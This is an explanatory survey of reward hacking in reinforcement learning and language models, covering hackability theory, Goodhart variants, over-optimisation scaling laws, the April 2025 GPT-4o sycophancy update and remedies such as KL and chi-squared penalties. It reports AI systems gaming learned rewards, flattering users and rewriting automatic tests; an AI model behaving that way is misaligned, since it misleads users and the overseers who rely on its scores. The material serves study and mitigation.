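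## How far can a learned reward be optimised before it stops tracking the goal?

Optimising an imperfect learned reward usually raises the agent's true score at first, but the true score then often levels off or falls while the learned reward keeps climbing. In theory, almost any imperfect reward makes such a decline possible. How soon it begins depends on the reward model's size, the labels it was trained on, the kind of errors it makes and how hard the agent searches for high reward. Researchers have measured this most closely in language models.

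### A definition of hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under the two rewards. The rewards are hackable if some π and π′ satisfy

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under one of them does not count as a reversal.

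How far a learned reward can be optimised depends on which policies the agent can use. In the earlier Pong example, where the learned reward ignored wins, losing, rallying and winning had true returns of −20, 0 and 19 and learned returns of −20, 0 and −1. If the agent can only lose or rally, the two rewards give the same returns and are unhackable. Adding the winning policy makes them hackable, because winning has a higher true return than rallying but a lower learned return.

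If the winning policy never misses, its true return is 20 and its learned return is 0. The learned reward then ties winning with rallying, and the rewards are unhackable on these three policies. But an agent may also choose between policies at random. If it plays the winning policy in three games out of four and the losing policy in the fourth, its true return averages 10 and its learned return −5. Rallying earns 0 under both, so the two rewards again rank the mixture and rallying in opposite orders.

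The general argument works the same way. Mixing the best policy with the worst can produce any return in between. Rallying matches an even mixture of winning and losing under the true reward, but matches always winning under the learned reward. Any mixture between those two, such as winning three games in four, therefore ranks above rallying under the true reward and below it under the learned one. The two rewards avoid such disagreements only if every policy matches the same mixture under both, which means they rank all policies identically.

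Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with a finite number of states and actions, if the agent may use any policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same holds if the agent uses only policies close to the best, or only policies that rarely act at random.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. For any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is a different, non-constant reward that is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean or skip each of three rooms, with a true reward of 1 per clean room. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

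One suggestion is to treat a learned reward as an aid to training a policy, not as a statement of the goal for an agent to maximise. A developer would use the reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then test the policy itself before using it.

The theorem is a weaker warning than it may seem, because a reversal between two almost equally good policies counts as much as the reversal between rallying and winning, and policies that no training run would ever find count too. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. Calling a reward hackable also does not distinguish good reward models from bad ones, since nearly every learned reward is hackable.

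### Could a better reward model solve the problem?

Supporters of reward modelling treat these exploits as errors that better training data could in principle remove. With unlimited data of the right kind and a large enough network, a reward model could learn the correct reward, if only by memorising every case. People can also label each exploit when the agent finds it. Supporters concede that nobody knows whether this will work in practice, and that it may be the approach's greatest weakness. They don't expect better data to stop an agent from interfering with the system that computes its reward, for example by overwriting the stored number. Preventing that takes more secure software, since the reward model may already be accurate.

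The two positions are compatible. By the theorem, a reversal remains until the two rankings match exactly, but according to the reply, the remaining reversals can become too small or too rare to matter. The Atari experiments give the reply some support, because Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent hacking only after labelling stopped. But the earlier results on error and regret showed that a guarantee can require extreme accuracy. New labels also help only if the judge can recognise the exploit, and judges who mistook hovering for grasping would have kept rewarding the robot hand.

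### Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this. Most failures of learned rewards fit one or more of them.

**Regressional.** A very high measurement usually owes something to luck, so selecting for it also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

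expected true value = measured value × goal variance / (goal variance + error variance)

If true values and the reward model's errors have equal variances, an answer that the model scores at 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. The score overstates the answer's value, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) see this effect in language models whose true scores rise more slowly than their learned scores. They also point out that this effect cannot explain why true scores later fall.

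**Extremal** failures occur when optimisation pushes the agent into situations where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the learned relationship was only roughly right. In the spinning Reacher arm example, a small reward for joint speed did no harm until the arm moved far faster than anything in the training data. It can also happen because the relationship changes at some boundary. For the feeding robot, moving the spoon forward was good until it reached the mouth and bad afterwards.

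In a **causal** failure, an agent changes the measure without affecting the goal. In the grid world with the glass of water, an agent that reached the goal stopped, which let the water settle, but stopping anywhere could have the same result. Manheim and Garrabrant call this intermediary intervention, because the agent acts on a link in the causal chain from goal to measure.

In the **adversarial** case, someone with different aims exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The robot hand fits this case only loosely, because nothing suggests it had aims of its own. A closer example is the language model that broke promises more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

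In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of over-optimising depends on the tails of the error distribution, and so largely on how common very large errors are. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when over-optimising is useless for the goal, and a strong one when it is harmful.

Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right and overrates the other one by 10 points. An answer that scores 3 almost certainly has a true quality of 3. An answer that scores 10 is almost certainly an average answer overrated by 10 points, because a true quality of 10 is much rarer than such an error. Selecting answers that score 3 would therefore yield good answers, but selecting those that score 10 would be no better than choosing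 at random. If the overrated answers also tended to be worse than average, it would be worse than choosing at random.

### More capable agents, lower true scores

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how an agent's abilities affect reward hacking. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies whose networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. On five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

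In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one of these cases, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and never merged.

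Rewarding average speed can favour a car that stops instead of merging. Suppose 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second when nobody merges, and all 20 travel at 28 when the last car joins them. If that car stops instead, the average rises from 28 to 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5, but its passengers never arrive. A small network that cannot find this policy is safer only because it is less capable.

Control precision and training time mattered as well as network size. Finer control over the cars' acceleration reduced the true reward and left the flawed one about the same. In a version of Riverraid whose reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

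Greater ability did not always lower the true reward. Another Riverraid reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. Pan and colleagues designed the nine rewards to be flawed, so the five failures don't show how often ordinary rewards fail. The sudden drops are more informative, because extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted them.

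### Whole answers and a penalty for change

Language-model developers adopted the same basic method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads a prompt and chooses the better of two complete answers. The language model is the policy, and the rest of the method is unchanged.

Comparing whole answers avoids some of the problems of comparing clips. Both answers respond to the same prompt and are complete, so the judge does not have to guess how either would continue. She still cannot see whether advice works once someone follows it, and her choice still shows only which answer she prefers, not by how much.

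The starting point also differs. An Atari agent begins by pressing buttons at random, so there is no reason to keep it close to that behaviour. A language model can already write sensible answers, and developers usually penalise it for moving away from them. The training objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give it, is to maximise

average learned reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

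The KL divergence measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the starting model's. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the new model's answers. If the starting model gave some answer 1 per cent of the time and the new one always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

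A small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how the strength of the penalty matters. A model can give a good answer (quality 0.9), a middling one (0.6) or a bad one (0.4). The learned reward gives a weight of 0.6 to quality and 0.4 to an irrelevant feature. Suppose that only the bad answer has this feature, so the three rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula from the drawer-opening example, which multiplies each starting frequency by exp(reward / β), gives these ideal results:

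| Penalty β | Good answer | Middling answer | Bad answer | KL divergence | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 3.05 | 0.47 |

The reward model is the same in every row. With a strong penalty, training mainly moves the model from the middling answer to the good one, and the reward ranks those two correctly. As the penalty weakens, the bad answer becomes the most common, although it was rare at the start.

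### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in GPT-3 language models. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true reward. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They reserved 10,000 pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

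The team optimised against these smaller models using reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, the usual formula for the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score followed these curves:

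- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting model has a score of 0. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly that gain erodes. This β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty.

The following table uses illustrative values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, for best-of-n:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
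|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit. The score peaks at d = α / 2β, which here means about 150 answers, and searching through 60,000 gives a worse result than searching through ten. For reinforcement learning, the curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5 peaks at a divergence of about 7 and falls back to the starting score at about 55. These divergences can't be compared between the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same improvement.

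Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported and fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Results vary a good deal between prompts, which the averages don't show. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher but which had a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, as its preference for the pothole answer over the sponge illustrates.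 The experiment measured the difference between the two reward models, so it did not capture any difference between the gold model and what people want.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score fell more slowly. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the falling scores mainly to extremal errors and interpret the smaller β as a sign that larger models are more robust.

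The size of the language model mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with a similar gap between learned and gold scores. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks hack more. The results may differ because both language models could already write competent answers, while the small traffic networks could not find the exploit at all. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so a threshold like the ones in the traffic task could lie outside that range.

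Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that adjust a language model directly to fit comparisons, with GPT-4 judging the results. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more firmly than they support any exact formula.

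### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over-optimised language models seldom fail as completely as the Atari agents did. Wang and colleagues write that these models instead learn to look good to the evaluator, for example by giving long answers, sounding deferential or agreeing with the user. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that showed the last of these behaviours, called sycophancy. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

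OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

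Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who compared the new model with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

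The user trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such trials. If people reward flattery in the moment, both the training and the trial will favour it. The labels themselves would then reward something other than the goal, as they did when the Atari judges preferred hitting the ball to scoring. In the best-of-n experiments, by contrast, the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

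OpenAI's account is the best available, but it contains no measurements, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The company does not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. The wider evidence has a similar gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies were mostly observational and often could not establish whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or a combination of the two made models more sycophantic.

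### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user would give an answer a "love" reaction. The researchers gave this prediction a moderate or a heavy weight in training and compared both versions with the existing model, using at least a million real prompts for each. The rate of love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent with the moderate weight and by 28 per cent with the heavy one. The heavily weighted version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because friendly farewells attract love reactions.

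Reactions from real users increased as the learned reward predicted, but the drawbacks were visible only in the conversations. Because the main result was the reaction rate, the test cannot show whether the moderate version served users better or only pleased them more. The largest increases came in emotional uses such as companionship and relationship support, where that distinction matters most.

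Some reward models stop tracking the goal much sooner. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a reward model to predict an expert model's scores. When the reward model learned from the scores alone, the language model over-optimised it within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Updating the reward model on new answers restored its agreement with the expert, but the next round of training over-optimised it again just as quickly. A version that also learned from the expert's written comments was harder to over-optimise. Because the labels were scores rather than comparisons, the 200-step figure may not apply to ordinary preference training.

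(Wang and colleagues also describe models that rewrite the automatic tests used to check their work, but those rewards contain no learned preference.)

The most direct answer so far to how much optimisation a given number of labels can support comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They propose that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

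√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

Both limits come from the mathematics of picking the best of many random draws. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase in draws brings a smaller gain. A small K limits how selective the new model can be. If M is small, the labels cover few answers, and the model has no basis for choosing among the rest.

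The formula implies that the divergence K should grow in proportion to ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence, and doubling the divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. A smaller K wastes some of the information in the labels, while a larger K exposes the policy to more of the reward model's errors without raising the achievable gain.

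To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used them to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score at any level of selection. A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks. When the labels came from a noisy judge that disagreed with the gold model's ranking on a third of pairs, the line explained about 95 per cent.

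The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but they distinguish less well between √(ln M) and ln M, which fitted the smallest reward model almost equally well. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(ln M), the 500-fold increase in labels would have raised it by only 40 per cent. The experiment also selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, whereas a model that changes through reinforcement learning can move towards answers that no such sample would contain, as the Reacher arm did when it gradually sped up. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with reinforcement learning and with human judges to future work.

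## Which remedies work, and how far?

Collecting labels throughout training has worked best against agents that exploit errors in a learned reward, but it cannot correct a judge who is consistently mistaken. Penalising unfamiliar behaviour also works if someone can supply a reasonable policy for the agent to stay close to. When a rough hand-written reward exists, repairing it can take fewer labels than learning a new one. Nobody has yet shown that training without a reward model prevents reward hacking. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated judges.

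### Labels throughout training

New labels bring the learned reward back in line with the judge's preferences. Once the judge sees clips of an exploit, her answers lower its reward. In the Atari games, persistent reward hacking appeared only after labelling had stopped. Ibarz and colleagues compare this process to adversarial training, in which developers train a network on the inputs that fool it.

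The correction can begin only when the exploit is common enough to appear in the clips. Late in an Atari run, the judge compares five new, randomly chosen pairs of clips every 100,000 steps. An exploit that appears in half of all clips will show up in about four of those five pairs. If it appears in one clip in a hundred, the judge will see it about once in 50 pairs, or once in a million steps. That delay matters little in a video game, but it would matter in a task where a single bad action can cause serious harm.

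The delay also helps explain why scores sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose. Those runs recovered, but stopping training during such a drop would have left a policy that was hacking the reward. The learned reward would not have shown this, so the finished policy needs a separate check.

Fresh labels do not always stop reward hacking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested them in a grid world where a robot earns a reward the first time it visits each tomato plant. After 1,800 labels, an agent that was learning its reward from scratch went to one plant and stayed there. In every pair labelled so far, the trajectory with more visits to tomato plants had been better, so the reward model had learned to reward every visit. Later labels improved the agent's performance, but it then fell again.

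This experiment may have gone worse than the Atari runs for two reasons. Its labels covered whole 100-step trajectories, which makes it harder to work out which steps mattered. Each round also trained a new policy from random weights on the latest reward model, much like a relearning test, whereas the Atari agents kept adjusting their existing policies.

Cost also limits the number of labels when the judges have to be experts. If judges cannot see the exploit, as with the hovering robot hand, more labels only repeat the mistake. Such cases need other remedies, such as adding depth cues to the video or training judges to make choices that better match the preference model.

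### Which clips should the judge see?

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to use scarce labels on pairs about which several reward models disagree. Christiano and colleagues found that this method did worse than random choice on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it did not improve on random choice and slowed the reward model's updates. The agent that stayed at one tomato was also trained with labels on pairs chosen this way, using an ensemble of five models.

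Disagreement between the models does not measure how much an answer would change the agent's behaviour, since two models may disagree about a situation that no good policy would ever enter. Christiano and colleagues call choosing questions by disagreement a crude approximation. They would prefer to choose each question by the expected value of its answer, which is much harder to calculate.

Selecting pairs by disagreement also misses errors that all the models share. Suppose all three reward models in Pong have failed to learn that winning a point is good. When one clip shows a won point and the other shows nothing notable, each model gives either clip a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The predictions don't vary, so the selection program puts this pair at the bottom of its list, even though labelling it would correct the error.

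Choosing better segments to compare can still help when there are very few labels, as it did for Yang and colleagues' OPRIDE. However, their agents learned from recorded behaviour, which already offered varied segments to compare. An agent that learns by trial and error can show the judge only its current behaviour.

### Discounting doubtful rewards

Another group of remedies is meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors that remain in the learned reward. The simplest is to average several reward models, which removed spurious rewards from unvisited cells in McKinney and colleagues' grid world but was less effective on a language model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) used a small reward model as the learned reward and a much larger one as the true reward. An ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the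 starting policy.

A stronger version lowers the value of an action when the estimates of that value disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

Here μ is the average of several estimates of the action's value, σₘ is the spread of those estimates, and σₕ is the spread of three annotators' ratings. The constants α and β weight the two spreads, and λ sets the strength of the discount. With α and β at 0.5 and λ at 5, an action with a value of 8 and both spreads at 1 scores 8 / 6, or about 1.3. The agent would prefer an action with a value of 4 and no disagreement, which scores 4.

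Singha tested this in grid worlds with traps that give a reward but harm the true goal. On a 10 × 10 grid, trap visits over the last 100 episodes fell 93.6 per cent, from about 4,290 for a standard deep Q-learning agent to 274. In a separate comparison of variants, the agent hit the trap on average about 16 times without any of these measures, about 14 times when it estimated both kinds of uncertainty but did not act on them, and close to zero times with the discount.

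This is weak evidence for reward learning from comparisons. The annotators were programs that gave numerical ratings, and Singha designed them to disagree about the traps: one gave ratings close to the true penalty, one gave mildly positive ratings and one gave erratic ratings. Their disagreement therefore flagged the traps. It would not flag a mistake that all the judges shared, such as taking a hovering hand for a grasping one.

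The agent avoided the traps but still did not do the task well. Its true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but remained negative. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but the returns in the same table, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

The formula also has a weakness when values are negative, because dividing a negative number brings it closer to zero. An action with an average value of −10 and a divisor of 5 scores −2, so the agent would choose it over a well-understood action worth −3. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score covers only positive values.

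### Staying close to known behaviour

Training can also penalize a policy for behaving differently from a trusted policy. This protects the last step, where the policy is trained on the learned reward. Such a penalty failed in Tien and colleagues' preliminary test on simulated robots. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out what kind of penalty can offer a guarantee.

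Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the learned reward produces a lower true return than that of a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. The definition assumes that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of r on the base policy's behaviour, but they may differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. This is a more practical standard than one under which almost every learned reward is hackable.

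For any policy that never does anything the base policy never does, they prove that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1 / r) × (learned gain / σ_learned − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The gains are improvements over the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward on the base policy's behaviour. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved. To calculate it, take how many times more common each situation and action has become, average this over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract 1. Maximising the right-hand side amounts to maximising

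learned return − σ_learned × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

In the example of the invented robot that could flail, reach or spin, the reward model overrated spinning, which made up 1 per cent of the data. If that data came from the base policy, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.94, and the penalty is about 1.66 × √χ².

| Policy | Learned reward | √χ² | Learned reward minus penalty | True reward |
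|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Always flail | 0 | 0.8 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Always reach | 10 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 10 |
| Always spin | 12 | 9.9 | −4.6 | −5 |

Without the penalty, the robot always spins. With it, the best policy reaches 96 per cent of the time and spins the other 4 per cent, for an average true reward of 9.4. The reward model is still wrong about spinning, but the robot can no longer gain much from the error.

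This penalty differs in two ways from the KL penalty that language-model developers use. It rises much faster for rare behaviour. A policy that always spins has a KL divergence of 4.6 but a χ² divergence of 99. It also compares the situations that the two policies reach, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only their choices in each situation. This matters in long tasks. A policy that gives a diabetes patient slightly less insulin at each step makes nearly the same choices as the base policy, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on choices alone can give a guarantee like theirs. When a language model writes a single answer to a prompt, there are no later situations, so the two comparisons are equivalent.

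They tested the penalties on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks, a language model, and a tomato-watering grid world. For each method, the table gives the median true return over five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
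| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The χ² penalty closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic task. On the language model, its advantage over the KL penalty was small.

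These results show how well the penalty can work at the right strength, but Laidlaw and colleagues used the true return to choose that strength. Someone who has only the learned reward cannot do that, and no one has a principled way to estimate r.

Liu and colleagues take a more pessimistic approach. Their agent maximises its return under the worst reward that still has a correlation of r with the learned one. If p is the learned gain in standard deviations, the guaranteed true gain, also in standard deviations, is

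r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

This guarantee can be tighter because it leaves out the part of the change in behaviour that the learned reward accounts for. In the example, the true gain from always reaching is 6.05. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees a gain of at least 4.1, and this one guarantees at least 5.1.

The earlier method estimates χ² with a second network, which learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues also found that this network had received too little training, so the agent still visited situations that the base policy never reached, where the guarantee does not apply. More training greatly reduced these visits.

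The pessimistic agents had better worst-case returns than the earlier method, but their true returns were only competitive. Their advantage in worst-case return is expected, because they were trained to maximise it. The worst-case calculation also left out any trajectory that went beyond the base policy's behaviour. For each task, Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. This procedure has the advantage of not requiring the true reward.

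In principle, these penalties can also limit the damage from a mistaken judge, because r measures agreement with the true goal rather than with her labels. If the base policy rarely hovers in front of the ball, a robot hand that hovered there all the time would incur a large penalty. Nobody has tested this on the robot hand.

The main limitation is that the agent needs a good policy to stay close to. A Pong agent kept close to random play will keep losing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that weakening the penalty doesn't solve this, because the agent can then exploit the reward again. When the base policy is poor, the reward has to improve.

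### Repairing a hand-written reward

The correction that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add to a hand-written reward is a neural network that begins at zero. Each round of repair has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, such as a simple existing controller, and have a judge compare each trajectory from one with each trajectory from the other.
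3. Fit the correction to all the comparisons collected so far.

An ordinary preference loss does not specify how to fix a wrong ranking. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 12 to a trajectory in which the robot stands in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered, and 8 to one in which it waters them. The judge prefers the watering trajectory. Either adding 5 to the watering trajectory or subtracting 5 from the sprinkler one would fix the ranking. The method adds a term to the loss that discourages changes to the preferred trajectory, so it tends to subtract, on the reasoning that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by overrating something. Another term discourages any change to pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. Both terms weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, which lets the method fix other kinds of error too.

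The tests used the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks and a harder version of the tomato grid. Simulated judges supplied 361 labels per round for the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. Collecting 361 labels requires only 19 trajectories from each policy, but a person would still have to make each comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say collecting so many from experts would be prohibitively expensive.

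After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than every rival method in three of the tasks. The rivals included a version of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty applied to the unrepaired reward. In the traffic task, the repaired rewards matched a reward learned from scratch. Each result averages only three runs, but the method significantly outperformed every rival in at least one round of each task except traffic.

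The choice of comparisons was as important as the new loss. An earlier method, from *Residual Reward Models*, also learns a correction but compares trajectories from the current policy with one another. In the tomato grid, that policy headed straight for the sprinkler. The judge preferred trajectories that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for that route. The agent never explored the tomatoes in the other half of the grid, and further labels did not help. Trajectories from the reference policy show the judge different behavior. They don't have to be good, since repair matched or beat competing methods even when the reference policy was random.

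Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes a judge who compares trajectories by regret and makes no errors. It does not cover the experiments, where the judges compared total rewards and sometimes made mistakes.

The method also needs a hand-written reward that is good enough to be worth repairing. The only formula available for a backflip may be a poor one, and there may be no formula at all for scrambling an egg well.

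### Training without a reward model

If agents exploit errors in reward models, one response is to train the policy directly on comparisons. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2023, called contrastive preference learning. It assumes that people judge clips by regret, and so by the advantage of each action. For an agent that is also rewarded for varying its actions, the optimal advantage of an action equals a constant α times the logarithm of the probability with which the best policy chooses it. The policy's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the learned reward in the Bradley-Terry formula:

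P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (Σ ln π(a₁|s₁) − Σ ln π(a₂|s₂))))

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, and each sum runs over the steps of one clip, with discounting left out. Training makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other clip. The method does not maximise a reward or need a separate reinforcement learning stage, so it can learn from a fixed set of labels.

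SP3O, the 2026 method from Assmus and colleagues, collects new comparisons as the policy changes. For each pair of clips, it asks for many judgements and turns the share q that favour clip 1 into an estimated difference in value:

D = ln(q / (1 − q))

If 37 of 50 answers favour clip 1, D is about 1.05. If only 13 do, it is −1.05. The policy then changes to increase the average of

D × (product of π_new / π_old over clip 1) × (product of π_previous / π_old over clip 2)

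π_old is the policy that produced the clips, π_previous is the policy just before this update, and π_new is the policy after it. When D is positive, the update makes the actions in clip 1 more likely, and when D is negative, it makes them less likely. The last factor only weights the pair. SP3O also limits how much credit it gives for changing the probability of any one action, so that the policy does not move too far from the behaviour the judge has seen.

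Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that have no reward model, on three simulated robots. In the longest tasks, SP3O did best on every robot with at least one of the clip lengths they tried. They did not compare it with a method that learns a reward, so the results don't show how removing the reward model affects performance.

The robot experiments also used far more judgements than people could supply. The clips compared in each update had as many steps in total as 45 pairs of full trajectories, and the simulated judge answered 50 times per pair of clips. For a 1,000-step task and 50-step clips, that comes to 900 pairs and 45,000 answers per update, or 4.5 million answers over the 100 updates in a run. The 2017 Atari agents each needed 5,500 answers. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest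 that a learned model of the judge's preferences could reduce the number of questions, but say it might bring back the problems of a reward model.

SP3O removes one route to reward hacking. The agent has no frozen reward model to exploit over millions of steps, and the judge sees each new stage of behaviour. If the agent started jumping towards the key in Montezuma's Revenge without taking it, it would keep doing so only if the judge preferred those clips. But this protection comes largely from the fresh labels, which protect an ordinary reward model in much the same way.

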